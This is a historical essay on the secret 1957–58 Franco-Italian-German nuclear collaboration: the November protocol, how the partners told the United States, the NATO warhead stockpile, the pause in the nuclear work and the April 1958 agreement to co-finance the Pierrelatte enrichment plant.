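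### What the ministers agreed

The protocol takes up at most two pages of the French edition, enough for principles and a list of fields but hardly for a plan to build a bomb.

The protocol took over the main ideas of the agreement between Strauss and Chaban-Delmas, in which the two countries had agreed to produce aircraft and missiles together but had agreed only on research in the nuclear field. Moretti writes only that the protocol "contemplated the possibility of atomic military cooperation". He also thinks that historians have paid too much attention to the bomb and too little to the conventional weapons, which were part of the collaboration from the start.

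The phrase "military applications of atomic energy" clearly includes bombs, but it could also cover a submarine reactor. This ambiguity led to conflicting accounts of a joint scientific commission that the three countries later discussed. According to one report, the commission would be responsible for research and development of nuclear weapons; according to another, it would study only atomic propulsion. Moretti could not establish which was correct. Even so, the phrase went further than anything the historians quote from the Colomb-Béchar agreement, which probably covered atomic work only because the ministers had not excluded it.

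Three ministers of the same rank signed the same text, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a special restriction on Germany or a junior status for Italy. This formal equality mattered to Bonn, which in 1954 had accepted a ban that its partners had not. In practice the three were far from equal. France and Germany had worked out the substance before Taviani signed, and only France had plutonium reactors, a weapons office and a desert for testing.

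The November protocol committed the three countries to work together but did not commit any of them to pay for a bomb. Neither Moretti nor Soutou reports a sum of money or a division of costs in its text, though Soutou writes that West Germany and Italy would have taken over part of the budget. The three countries first agreed to share the cost of a particular nuclear facility, the enrichment plant, in April 1958.

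The ministers kept the protocol itself secret. In January, by contrast, France and West Germany had asked NATO to circulate at least a mild version of the Colomb-Béchar agreement. Trueheart later forwarded that version to Washington.

The protocol was an agreement between defence ministers, not a treaty ratified by parliaments, so it depended a good deal on who was in office. When Pierre Pflimlin succeeded Gaillard in May 1958, the French thought it necessary to assure the Germans and Italians that the new government would apply the protocol in full.

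In the seven weeks after the signing, participants gave differing accounts of the agreement that went well beyond this. On 6 December Giuseppe Pella, the Italian foreign minister, admitted to Dulles that the talks had dealt with atomic warheads as well as missiles. Eight days later Adenauer spoke to Dulles of a project for research on nuclear weapons. In January Taviani told American diplomats that each of the three countries was to have a small stockpile of warheads by 1963.

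Taviani, who signed the protocol, gives the most specific account of it. But he was speaking to the Americans, whom he had reasons to impress or reassure. His account includes a date and a stockpile for each country, which are hard to reconcile with a protocol that, as far as historians report, only opened the way to nuclear cooperation. He may have been describing what the ministers hoped for or what their chiefs of staff had discussed. It would be unsafe to treat the 1963 stockpiles as a term of the agreement.

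A later set of Italian papers raises a similar problem. The Wilson Center's summary of the *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) describes progress reports on the development of "co-owned nuclear weapons" under the 1957 agreement, but that wording is the archive cataloguers' own. Moretti studied the records of a three-power air commission from the same month, May 1960, and found that the delegations listed missiles they wanted, some of them able to carry nuclear warheads. Wanting such missiles does not amount to owning the warheads jointly.

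### Making the bomb outside Germany

West Germany's promise of 1954 covered only the manufacture of atomic weapons on its own territory, so a joint project could respect it by manufacturing them in France. West Germany could help pay for a French plant, German engineers could work there, and laboratories in Germany could do research. The French could assemble the bombs at home and test them in the Algerian desert. If France then gave some to the German army, West Germany would possess atomic weapons without having manufactured any.

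Early in 1957 Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, then the French defence minister, had already described the same route for other restricted weapons, but he excluded atomic materials. Chaban-Delmas, who was defence minister by November, signed a text that expressly included military atomic energy.

The definition attached to the Paris Agreements treated any part specially designed for an atomic weapon as an atomic weapon itself, so a German company could not have made, for example, a bomb's casing or detonating system and shipped it to France. It could have sold general-purpose machine tools and chemical equipment, which Soutou says the French most wanted from German industry.

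Under a rule recorded in CVCE's *Draft protocol on armaments to be controlled* (1954), the WEU Council would decide by majority vote how large a stock of bombs France could keep on the European mainland. If each of the seven members had one vote, France, West Germany and Italy would have been one vote short of a majority. They would have needed the support of Britain or one of the Benelux countries, which in 1954 had intended to renounce such weapons for themselves.

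This rule also had gaps. It applied to the European mainland, so bombs in Algeria, which France then governed, would not have counted. It limited the countries that kept the right to produce, and its wording did not cover bombs that one of them had handed to Germany. Anthony Eden had held in 1954 that arming German forces with atomic weapons needed the unanimous approval of NATO's council. If he was right, any ally could have blocked that step. But the three Western powers had not agreed on this point in 1954, and nobody had tested it since.

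The arrangement was therefore probably legal until delivery, and its legality was debatable after that. It may still have been dishonest. In its defence, Dulles had been content with a narrow promise in 1954, but the other WEU members had accepted German rearmament partly because they thought the promise would keep Germany from having a bomb. In February 1957, when the collaboration was much more limited, British officials had already complained that joint research would let the Germans get round their undertaking. The protocol's secrecy suggests that the ministers expected others to see it that way too.

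### Who would hold the weapons

Soutou admits that it is not known exactly how far the nuclear cooperation was supposed to go beyond the enrichment plant, but he is sure that West Germany and Italy would have had some access to any bombs France made. He describes two possible arrangements. The three countries could have used a dual-key system, or France could have stored the bombs on its own territory in normal times and delivered them to its partners in a period of tension or war.

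Under dual key, a German squadron might have had French bombs at its base, but Bonn and Paris would both have had to agree before it could use them. Bonn could have vetoed their use by German aircraft but could not have ordered it alone. For Germany, this would have resembled an arrangement with the United States, except that a French prime minister would have held the second key.

If France had delivered the bombs only in a crisis, its partners would have had none in peacetime, which West Germany could have explained more easily to its neighbours. Once the French had handed them over, the German government might have been able to use them without asking again, depending on the terms. But the French would have had to decide early, when handing nuclear weapons to the Germans might itself provoke a Soviet attack. Moving the bombs would also have taken time, and a surprise attack might not have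 left enough.

Under either system, Germany and Italy would have had access to a French weapon rather than national programmes of their own, and that access would have been only as reliable as French consent. One reason for Bonn to trust French consent more than American consent was geographical. A Soviet army that had crossed West Germany would be on the French border but still an ocean away from the United States. However, France was much easier to destroy than the United States and would have had far fewer bombs. The 1952 plutonium plan would have yielded five to ten bombs a year, a very weak deterrent when divided among three countries, which helps explain why the partners soon turned to a plant for enriching uranium.

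Moretti is more sceptical than Soutou. He writes of whatever plan "may or may not have existed" for a European atomic deterrent, and emphasises the practical obstacles. Both views fit the November protocol as they describe it. Soutou's two forms of access are best read as options the partners would have had to negotiate if the project had got that far, and there is no sign that they had settled on either when they signed.

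### Who knew

In Paris, the cabinet members at the closed meeting, the defence ministry and at least part of the foreign ministry shared the secret. This was an improvement on the previous year, when the foreign ministry had strongly opposed the agreement to help Israel with plutonium. This time the foreign minister was writing to his ambassadors about the project during the negotiations.

On the German side, Adenauer and Strauss certainly knew, though it is less clear how closely Adenauer was following the details. *Memorandum of Conversation with Chancellor Adenauer* (Dulles, 1957) records Dulles's meeting with Adenauer in Paris on 14 December. According to the archive's summary, Dulles learned that the Franco-German project on nuclear weapons research would soon include Italy, but Taviani had signed at least two weeks earlier. Adenauer had been asking what to do about Italy since November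 1956, so it would be strange if nobody had told him about the signing. He may have meant that the Italians had not yet joined the practical work, or he may have preferred to make the project sound less advanced than it was.

Taviani's signature did not mean that the whole Italian government supported him. Pella knew about the collaboration by 6 December, when Dulles pressed him on it, and so did Manlio Brosio, the ambassador in Washington, whose diary describes the conversation. General Giuseppe Mancinelli, the chief of the defence staff, discussed the collaboration with American embassy officials that month and recommended it as a steadying influence on France. Moretti's account gives no role to the prime minister, Adone Zoli. Amintore Fanfani, who became prime minister in July 1958, complained to Adenauer that December that the whole mess over atomic weapons could have been avoided if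 the three defence ministers had followed political directives. Fanfani had an obvious interest in blaming ministers who had acted before he took office, but Taviani also came to think that the project's weakest point had been its lack of a "political supporting structure".

The other members of the WEU learned very little. On 12 February 1958, some eleven weeks after the signing, the three governments made a joint statement to the WEU Council about their cooperation in arms production. They promised to tell the armaments committees of the WEU and NATO which weapons they had selected, so that other states could take part, according to CVCE's *Extract from minutes of the 108th meeting of the WEU Council* (1958). Chauvel (1958), the French ambassador in London, reported to Pineau that the British representative, Sir Anthony Rumbold, then asked which arms the three-power agreement covered, how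 other countries could join, and whether the three governments had signed any other formal agreements. Rumbold also suggested that they send the WEU the texts of all their bilateral agreements.

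## Disclosure, the American response and the pause, December 1957 to March 1958

German ministers wanted to hide F-I-G's nuclear work mainly from Moscow and from the public abroad. Lahti finds that Franz Josef Strauss and Heinrich von Brentano both gave those reasons for secrecy in November 1957, while Adenauer told the French that he would join but wanted no trouble with the White House. Trouble was certain if the Americans found out on their own, so German and then Italian ministers began telling them about the project almost at once. They disclosed it gradually, starting with the mildest version.

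### What the partners told Washington

Von Brentano was the first to tell the Americans. On 21 November, a few days before the three defence ministers signed their protocol, he told John Foster Dulles that France had proposed joint "basic research" and that the Europeans planned an armaments research centre for projects such as mid-range missiles. He added that West Germany also wanted to take part in military nuclear research, and that the United States should have a central role. A State Department official objected that a separate European effort made little economic sense, and Dulles said it would be wasteful for one NATO country after another to pursue nuclear weapons. Neither asked the Germans to stop, though this was the best moment to do so.

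Pella, the Italian foreign minister, was more reluctant. On 6 December he admitted, only because Dulles insisted, that the talks had covered warheads. Moretti, in Bini and Londero, describes him as confessing "almost hat in hand". Dulles already knew about the nuclear research, but this admission was much more specific. Dulles asked that there be no surprises at the NATO summit in Paris ten days later.

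Adenauer raised the subject when he met Dulles in Paris on 14 December. According to Dulles's record, Adenauer did not know whether the Americans had been "officially and adequately advised" and promised to see that they were. He also thought that other states should be able to join. Dulles replied that he knew about the project in a general way. He then suggested, as a purely personal thought, that a nuclear weapons authority of the three countries, the United States and Britain might be the best way to control the "undue spreading of nuclear weapons". Adenauer heartily approved of the idea.

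Dulles's idea would have let Washington take part in the project and given it a chance to slow the work down. It would also have required the United States to share a good deal with France, Germany and Italy that the McMahon Act still prohibited it from sharing. Dulles stressed that nobody had explored the idea, but Adenauer could easily have left the meeting believing that Dulles objected more to American exclusion from a European nuclear project than to the project itself.

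Three days later President Eisenhower may have added to this impression. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, December 17, 1957, 9 p.m.* (1957), he told Pella and the Italian prime minister, Adone Zoli, that if Italy, France and Germany drew closer, they would form a power comparable to the Soviet Union and the United States. He was talking about European integration in general and quickly added that the Belgians and the Dutch should be included. The memorandum contains no reference to the nuclear project, although Pella had admitted its existence to Dulles eleven days earlier.

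Taviani made the most detailed disclosure on 14 January 1958, when he told American diplomats in Rome that each country meant to have a small stockpile of warheads by 1963. He said the plan followed preliminary discussions among the three chiefs of staff. Moretti finds the statement both "puzzlingly candid" and calculated.

Two Americans had called on Taviani at eleven that morning to discuss what he should tell parliament about American atomic weapons in Italy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on that subject went to Washington on 17 January as an enclosure to despatch 877, and the report of his disclosure went the same day as despatch 878. Taviani probably discussed how to reassure Italian voters about American warheads in the same conversation in which he told the Americans that Italy expected to have some of its own.

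Another of Taviani's remarks makes this less odd. On 30 January the American ambassador, David Zellerbach, reported Taviani's hope that Washington would help France in a way that let it share its nuclear capability with Germany and Italy. If he wanted that, he had good reason to let the Americans know what the three countries might do without them. A day later Zellerbach reported that Italy did not mind which of the three got the weapons, as long as one of them did. That is hard to reconcile with a separate stockpile for each country, and suggests that nobody in Rome had a firm plan.

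### The offer at the NATO summit

NATO's fifteen heads of government met in Paris from 16 to 19 December. On the opening day the United States formally offered to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe under American control, as Past Daily's *President Eisenhower and NATO* (2022) recounts from the radio news of the time. Before the summit, Dulles had told the National Security Council that the United States would accept a plan for a NATO stockpile, which the French had first proposed.

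Under such a scheme, American troops guard the warheads at sites in Europe, and allied forces have the aircraft, guns or missiles to deliver them. The allies train with their own equipment in peacetime. In a war, the American president releases the warheads, and the allied units can use them without waiting for a shipment from the United States.

The Americans also offered intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from Western Europe. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957) records the decisions to establish stocks of warheads "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need" and to put the missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general. Deployment would depend on the agreement of "the states directly concerned". The allies also agreed to coordinate their research and production of modern weapons more closely.

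The leaders settled the defence text without major debate, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the United States Delegation at the NATO Heads of Government*. Eisenhower asked them to delete a sentence praising America's "generous and far-reaching offers" because he did not want his country singled out among equals. The Harvard Crimson's *NATO Conference Accepts Missiles for Western* (1957), however, described the result as a defence strategy "of U.S. design".

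The offer's value varied by country, and Italy could use it at once. Taviani told his American visitors that the United States would keep the warheads but Italians would man the missiles, whose use would therefore be "entirely subject to Italian control". This overstated Italy's control, because the dual-key arrangement gave it only a veto. On 24 January he announced that Italy would accept the missiles.

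West Germany was less interested in them, because its government held that missiles of this range were undesirable so close to the Iron Curtain. It did want access to warheads for shorter-range weapons, and Adenauer told Dulles he was confident that parliament would approve storing them in Germany. But he feared that once Soviet missiles could hit the United States, American opinion might change and the United States might even leave NATO. Dulles answered that Soviet bombers could already cause massive destruction there, so missiles would change little. His answer was sensible, but it did not resolve the old doubt about the American guarantee.

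France gained least, because the stockpile gave it no help with building a bomb and the United States would control the warheads. On the eve of the summit, Eisenhower spent an hour with the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, urging him to take a warmer view of the missiles, "apparently with some success", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Urges European Acceptance of US* (1957). Gaillard's speech on 18 December did not protest at the low rank the scheme gave France and its partners.

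The French instead presented their own plan to the alliance, the text of which CVCE reproduces. They argued that European countries could not accept having to import most of their weapons, and proposed a "joint regional programme" in which governments would agree on requirements, divide up studies and production, and perhaps set up joint funds for individual projects. France would provide a test centre and a missile training centre. The plan did not mention nuclear warheads. Any interested ally could join, and the French suggested a meeting in the second half of January.

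The American offer eventually gave the host countries more access to the warheads than its wording implied. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, but officials and Congress understood this to mean only that an ally would need to use force to take one. Lahti quotes a 1962 American document, according to which the protection was sometimes just "a flood-lit barbed wire fence" and one enlisted man at the gate. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Eisenhower allowed this deliberately. But in January 1958 the Europeans could judge the offer only by the principle the Americans had announced, that the warheads would stay in American hands.

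### Why Washington did not protest

On 18 January, four days after Taviani's disclosure, the State Department told its embassies in Rome and Paris that it would make no formal protest. It feared that trying to stop the three countries from making nuclear weapons might push them further towards doing so. The fear was reasonable, because the partners had come together partly out of resentment at being second-class allies, and an American veto would have given them another reason for it.

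Zellerbach had a more positive reason for patience, having written the day before that F-I-G was "preferable to unilateral French achievement of independent strength". This echoed General Mancinelli's argument that the project would steady France. But France was already preparing its own test, so the Americans might well have faced both an independent French bomb and a German share in later French bombs.

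Protest was also difficult because, as Lahti finds, the American government had no clear position on whether groups of European allies should be allowed to produce nuclear weapons together. Some State Department officials disliked this group because it left out Britain, supported the French national programme and might create three independent nuclear powers. They also worried that it would draw money away from NATO. Most of these complaints would have been much weaker if the three countries had admitted more allies and worked through NATO, and American diplomats spent the winter pressing for such changes.

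David Bruce, the American ambassador in Bonn, thought this was too soft. On 28 February he told Washington he was "troubled by secrecy and obscurity" surrounding the agreement. He argued that the partners could take silence for consent, and that strong objections might lead Adenauer to reject any nuclear effort outside American control. American officials suspected that Strauss was hiding some of his aims from the chancellor. Lahti shows that they were mistaken, since Adenauer was following the negotiations. Strauss later recalled that Adenauer had told him to go ahead with the enrichment plant but intended to pretend he knew nothing about it.

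Bruce's error only partly weakens his argument. Adenauer would not have been shocked to learn what Strauss was doing, but he had said from the start that he wanted no trouble with Washington. A private warning to him might have worked better than a formal protest to all three governments, and Dulles had missed a chance to give one in December.

The Americans preferred to discourage the Germans indirectly. They took a senior German official to see a plant producing Jupiter missiles. On 20 February he told the State Department that he had seen how much it took to produce Jupiters alone. He said he would warn Adenauer and Strauss that the continental Europeans would for years lack the resources to produce nuclear missiles. He doubted this would convince everyone in Bonn, and advised the Americans to offer more reassurance about who would control nuclear missiles in Europe.

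Strauss came to Washington in March, where his hosts planned to urge restraint and more openness. He told Dulles that F-I-G did not yet cover nuclear weapons, that Bonn had tried to persuade Paris not to build a bomb, and that Germany would be "quite satisfied" if atomic warheads were available in an emergency. This was very different from the account he had given American officials in Bonn a month earlier.

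Later writers disagree about the American position. Catherine McArdle Kelleher wrote that the plan apparently had Dulles's "direct blessing", while Jenifer Mackby and Walter Slocombe argue that the United States and Britain opposed it. Lahti, who cites both, places the American position between support and opposition. This fits the records best, because Dulles wanted to contain the project and said so, but never told the partners that the United States would object if they went ahead.

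### The Bonn meeting of 21 January

The three defence ministers met in Bonn on 21 January, a week after Taviani's disclosure, and agreed to suspend the nuclear part of the collaboration. They also created the Tripartite Military Committee to run their joint arms work. A steering committee, helped by sub-committees, would choose the types of weapon. It first met in Rome on 6 February. Some of the commissions under this structure kept working until 1973.

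The public was told only about the conventional side of the collaboration. The ministers' communiqué dealt with tanks, aircraft and anti-tank weapons, according to the New Zealand Press Association's report of 23 January, *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks*. The report also described plans for a low 30-ton tank suited to European terrain and for joint production of tactical missiles. The Germans also wanted a chain of radar stations across the continent, and wanted each country to produce what it made best. The only weapon NATO had standardised by then was a Belgian rifle.

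British newspapers were more interested in Britain's absence. In December the French had invited any ally that wished to come to a meeting in late January, but a German spokesman confirmed that Britain had received no invitation to this one. The reason given was that Britain and Germany already cooperated on arms. *The Times* called this "a curious explanation", given that Britain had the most to offer.

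It is unclear how complete the nuclear pause was. On 8 February Strauss told American officials that the three countries had agreed in January on a division of labour with common financing. Germany would concentrate on tanks and anti-tank missiles, Italy on anti-submarine devices and France on nuclear weapons. If the financing really was common, German and Italian money would have gone towards French bombs. Strauss may have been exaggerating or describing a plan for later, but his account suggests that he had not dropped the subject.

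The dates of the conflicting reports on the joint scientific commission, which may have belonged to the new committee, support the same interpretation. Bruce wrote on 25 January, four days after the meeting, that the commission would work on nuclear weapons. The Italian dispatch that limited its work to atomic propulsion is dated 15 February, three days after the partners began telling their allies about ship engines.

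### What the WEU Council heard

On 29 January Rumbold asked, on Britain's behalf, whether the three governments would soon tell the WEU Council about their agreement. Britain did not oppose all European nuclear cooperation, but it was bothered that others were organising it without Britain. According to *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959* (1994), British ministers had themselves briefly considered a European nuclear force under the WEU at the end of 1956.

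The partners answered with their joint statement of 12 February, which the Italian ambassador, Vittorio Zoppi, read out. He said that scientific research into the military use of nuclear energy was "not excluded", but that the partners had taken no decision and that any decision would take "due account of the Paris Agreements". They gave NATO much the same answer.

The statement was carefully worded, and parts of it were literally defensible. The November protocol had not committed anyone to build a bomb, and the ministers had since put the nuclear work aside. But they had signed a text that expressly included military applications of atomic energy, which goes further than not excluding them. They could also keep the promise about the Paris Agreements without changing their plan, which was to do the forbidden work in France.

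Zoppi also presented the collaboration as following principles that NATO's leaders had laid down in December, and traced it to the Bonn meeting in January, but the ministers had signed their protocol about three weeks before the NATO summit. He hoped that other countries would join the programmes, which matched the protocol's terms for conventional arms. The terms for nuclear work were much more restrictive. Lahti reports that outsiders would receive information only in return for their own, and only if the three partners specifically approved.

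Hans von Herwarth, the German ambassador, then listed rockets, guided missiles, aircraft, and army and naval equipment. According to the minutes, he added that his government's main interest "as regards the agreement concerning atomic energy" was propulsion for submarines and other ships. This was probably partly true, since the United States had offered its allies information on nuclear propulsion at the December summit, and the German defence ministry later pursued submarine reactors seriously. But his wording implied that an agreement on atomic energy existed, although Zoppi had just said that no decision had been taken, and nobody seems to have challenged him.

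Rumbold came closest to the truth when he asked whether the arrangement rested on a formal agreement or on a memorandum of understanding like those Britain had with France and Germany. If the three ambassadors knew that their defence ministers had signed a protocol in November, they could have told him so. Instead they promised to pass the question on to their governments.

The Dutch representative, Dirk Stikker, raised a procedural concern. The Netherlands and Britain had agreed to develop their own cooperation within the WEU and NATO, and he wanted the three governments to do the same and keep the WEU's Standing Armaments Committee informed. He called this a matter of principle "of the highest importance". Herwarth replied that his instructions were to tell the press that the arrangement came within the WEU and NATO framework. This was a weak answer, because a statement to the press did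 not oblige the three governments to show the committee anything.

The Belgian representative, Champenois, said that his government had received the news with great interest, "albeit with some perplexity". He had been instructed to ask for the text of the agreement, but after listening to the discussion he said he now understood that there was no formal text, and asked only for any memoranda that might exist. The minutes do not record anyone correcting him. Letting a close ally believe that the document did not exist was a more serious deception than anything in Zoppi's prepared statement.

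### German opposition

In West Germany any nuclear plan was politically risky, even one that relied on American warheads. On 5 April 1957 Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as relatively harmless. A week later the eighteen physicists replied in their declaration from Göttingen that each of these weapons could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that a hydrogen bomb could make the whole Ruhr uninhabitable. They thought a small country would be safest if it expressly gave up atomic weapons of every kind.

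Adenauer won the September election despite the scientists' opposition, but their stand created a practical difficulty for F-I-G. Germany was supposed to supply expertise as well as money, and many of its best-known nuclear scientists had publicly refused to take part.

The West German argument over nuclear arms peaked in March 1958, when the Social Democrats backed a national campaign against "atomic death" and the Bundestag debated the issue for several days. On 25 March Adenauer's majority voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons within NATO, unless a general disarmament agreement came first. This prepared the way for delivery systems with American warheads. Adenauer would have found it much harder to win a vote for bombs that Germany was secretly helping France to build.

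American officials counted on this opposition. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a strategy discussion with Dulles records a warning that F-I-G "may get into nuclear weapons production", but also the view that Germany had "strong public opinion controls".

### Why the nuclear work paused

Moretti reports that the ministers interrupted the nuclear work in January but does not say what reasons they gave, so any explanation has to rest on the timing and on what they did next. On 8 April, eleven weeks after the Bonn meeting, they signed an agreement to finance a French enrichment plant together.

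The NATO offer is a weak explanation for the pause. It suited Italy, and Strauss claimed in March that it would satisfy Germany. But it was as available in April as it had been in January, yet the three countries resumed nuclear cooperation. France, which was leading the project, had got very little from the offer.

The prospect of a better offer from Washington probably mattered more. Lahti notes that Paris was wary of antagonising Washington because it still hoped for American help with its own bomb. Congressional hearings on changing the atomic energy law opened on 29 January, eight days after the Bonn meeting. The French cabinet had linked joint production to continued American and British discrimination, so it would have been sensible to wait for the outcome. However, the partners stopped waiting before Congress had finished its hearings, which were still under way in mid-April.

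The partners' own doubts are harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from what they told the Americans. Each side accused the other of pressing for nuclear cooperation. The French claimed that they had never accepted the idea, and said they feared that Germany might gain a national capability through their programme. Some of this unease was surely real. But French ministers had made the proposal themselves, and in March Taviani was still willing to help France with its nuclear programme, although Italy had little direct interest in it. A few weeks later the governments were agreeing to pay for a plant, which they would not have done if their doubts had been decisive.

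The best explanation for the pause is that the ministers expected publicity. The newspaper reports and most of the allied questions came only after the Bonn meeting, but in January the ministers were already bringing their conventional collaboration into the open, with a press communiqué and an invitation to other allies. They were bound to face questions about nuclear weapons, and suspending that work allowed them to reply that they had taken no decision. The German government also had a difficult parliamentary debate ahead, which Adenauer had mentioned to Dulles in December. It is unclear whether the French and Germans knew how much Taviani had told the Americans a week before the Bonn meeting.

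The partners' actions in March fit this explanation. The steering committee met in Paris on 27 and 28 March, two days after the Bundestag vote, and agreed not to discuss the nuclear issue with NATO or WEU representatives, to avoid misunderstandings. Moretti suggests that the officers were simply less willing than politicians and diplomats to mislead their allies. But they would hardly have needed the rule if they had thought the nuclear work was over.

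## The April 1958 agreement on a shared uranium enrichment plant

On 8 April 1958 Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani agreed that their three countries would jointly finance an isotope separation plant in France. They signed in Rome, according to Klein's review of the German minister's memoirs, *Franz Josef Strauss, Die Erinnerungen* (1991). Soutou treats the plant as the only one of the three countries' nuclear projects that is certain.

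There is less evidence for the April agreement than for the protocol of November 1957, which appears in the official edition of French diplomatic papers. In his chapter in Bini and Londero, Moretti takes the date of the April text from Taviani's memoirs and quotes none of the text itself. Most of the information about its terms comes from later papers, some of them American.

France had already budgeted money for the plant as a national project when West Germany and Italy agreed to share in it. It made the first appropriation in July 1957, according to *Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Project* (McCone and Seaborg, 1963), which the heads of the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote for President Kennedy. France had pilot facilities at Saclay, near Paris, and in 1958 it told an international conference in Geneva that it would build the full plant at Pierrelatte, on the Rhône. It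 expected low-enriched uranium by 1962 and fully enriched uranium in 1963.

The plant had a military purpose from the beginning. Power stations that run on enriched uranium need only a few per cent of uranium-235, so a civilian plant could have stopped at that level. McCone and Seaborg point out that Pierrelatte could not make weapon-grade uranium without its high-enrichment section, which the early French plans included. In January 1958 Taviani had told the Americans that each country would have a few warheads by 1963, the year the French expected their first fully enriched uranium. He could have taken the date from the plans for the plant, though this may be a coincidence.

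The lower stages could also make reactor fuel, so a government could describe its contribution as energy policy. This probably made the plant the easiest part of the nuclear work to resume after the pause in January. Hughes (1963), who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, discussed this kind of justification in *Franco-German Military Nuclear Cooperation*, when rumours of a new French request for German money reached Washington. He thought the French could say that Germany was getting fuel for its power stations, and the Germans could say that they were only adding to the supply, as both governments could have done in 1958.

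### Why Euratom did not build the plant

France had first asked all the future members of Euratom to pay for an enrichment plant. The CEA wanted one because it depended on the United States for enriched uranium, and Segers notes that Washington strictly controlled the quantity and quality of what it sent. Belgium would not sell France uranium ore from the Congo at the low price it gave the Americans.

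The French delegation raised the idea of a common plant in July 1955. Deschamps, in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, gives the estimated cost as about 50 billion francs ($143 million at the official rate of the time) and the construction time as five to seven years. France wanted help with a plant of this size, even though its nuclear budget was four times that of the other five countries combined.

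The talks seemed to go well at first. Deschamps writes that on 4 November 1955 the experts of the Six agreed unanimously that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium. Segers reports that Bonn had instructed its delegation not to approve the experts' draft report of that date, which called for a joint plant and a monopoly over the supply of nuclear material. Both accounts can be true if the Germans accepted that Europe needed the uranium but disliked the report's proposals.

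The United States then made the plant look like a bad investment. In December 1955 one office in the State Department had suggested helping the Europeans build enrichment plants, with know-how and money. But on 22 February 1956 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would sell or lease 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for civilian reactors. The American price was less than half what a European plant would have had to charge, and the main condition was that the United States could monitor how buyers used the material. Within five weeks Spaak conceded that the offer made a European plant less important.

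In December 1956 France tried again, proposing that the Six start building the plant on 1 July 1957. At the last meeting of their study group, in May 1957, only France favoured immediate construction. The other five doubted that the plant would ever pay for itself. They also foresaw political trouble because its product could be used in bombs and the United States openly opposed it. That same month, three experts whom the Six had asked to set targets for Euratom criticised the plant's cost and electricity consumption. France appropriated its own first funds in July and sent its partners another memorandum in November, again without success.

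West Germany and Italy were among the five countries that held back in May 1957, but eleven months later their defence ministers agreed to help pay for a French plant. The economic case for a European plant is unlikely to have improved, since cheaper American uranium was still available for reactors. But the United States would not sell uranium for use without American supervision, which a weapons programme needs. It is hard to see why else the ministers would have agreed to help pay for the plant.

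Part of the change may reflect who was negotiating, since the defence ministers could judge the plant as a military asset, whereas the Euratom experts had to judge it as a supplier of fuel. Strauss had never opposed the plant itself. According to Segers, Paris and Bonn were discussing such a plant in 1956 as part of their defence cooperation, and Strauss had by then reacted favourably to the French plans, although he was still fighting Euratom's supply monopoly.

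Very few people seem to have known that he had signed anything. In 1963 Jean Lamberton, a former president of the French nuclear industry's association, told an American official that France had asked Germany to join the plant six or seven years earlier and been turned down. Lamberton's account fits the Euratom talks but omits the April 1958 agreement. Hughes, who recorded the remark in a review of Franco-German nuclear contacts, does not mention the agreement either.

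### What France wanted from its partners

Money was the most obvious reason to look for partners. Klein writes that Guy Mollet's government favoured developing a bomb after Suez but sought help from allies because of the likely cost. McCone and Seaborg report that by March 1963 the estimate for Pierrelatte had risen to $1 billion, several times the original figure, apparently excluding the high-enrichment section. They quote an official summary from the French budget debates of 1962, according to which it was "necessary to seek a means of rendering the costs bearable".

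The shares usually given for the April agreement are 45 per cent each for France and West Germany and 10 per cent for Italy. Neither Moretti nor Soutou confirms them or gives a total cost. The split is plausible, since it matches what the three countries could afford and their weight in the project, but it is not established.

It would also matter greatly whether the partners had promised percentages or fixed sums. A 45 per cent share would have been about $64 million at the 1955 estimate of $143 million for the plant, and $450 million at the 1963 estimate. If the partners had promised fixed sums, France would have had to cover the overrun alone. The ministers needed a rule for overruns because France had never built the technology at full scale, but neither historian reports one.

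France also wanted help from German industry. Soutou notes that it had also sought expertise from Israel, which sold it a new process for making heavy water. The later troubles at Pierrelatte support his view that German chemistry and precision machine tools would have been useful. McCone and Seaborg blamed the plant's delays on compressor seals and the porous barriers, and thought German firms knew a good deal about industrial seals. German scientists had little experience of gaseous diffusion, but there were many of them and they could have worked on the barriers. McCone and Seaborg suggested that technical help might benefit France more immediately than money. But the French had not foreseen the difficulties with the barriers, so in 1958 they probably wanted German engineering in general more than help with any particular part.

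Klein reads Strauss's memoirs as suggesting that Germany's part in the French nuclear programme may have come with a promise to buy French military equipment, notably the Mirage fighter. If so, the plant's cost to Germany went beyond its share of the construction budget. However, Strauss had an interest in linking the nuclear deal to the fighter purchase, because he later used the deal's failure to explain why Germany had bought an American aircraft.

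### The Italian terms

Italy is the only partner whose planned contribution and expected amount of uranium are known. At a meeting in June 1958, representatives of the CNRN, Italy's civilian nuclear research committee, agreed to contribute about 10 billion lire a year. In exchange, Moretti reports, the Italian government would receive "60 kilograms of uranium enriched at 95 per cent". These terms, agreed two months after the protocol, were a provisional deal between officials. At the end of August, the Italian defence staff had still not decided whether to submit its evaluation of the meeting to the Council of Ministers.

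Ten billion lire was $16 million at the official rate of about 625 lire to the dollar. The uranium would have contained 57 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency now defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. Italy would have received a little over twice that amount.

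Soutou uses a lower figure per weapon, equating some 50 kilograms of 93 per cent uranium with four or five bombs in his discussion of a later French contract with Iraq. By that measure, the Italian uranium would have been enough for about five. The two figures do not really conflict, because the agency's is a threshold for planning inspections and allows for losses in processing. By either figure, Italy would have received far more than it needed for a laboratory sample, but too little for a serious national arsenal unless deliveries continued for years.

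Italy was to pay every year, but it is unclear whether the 60 kilograms was a yearly delivery or the total. Ten yearly deliveries would have contained 570 kilograms of uranium-235, or almost 23 significant quantities.

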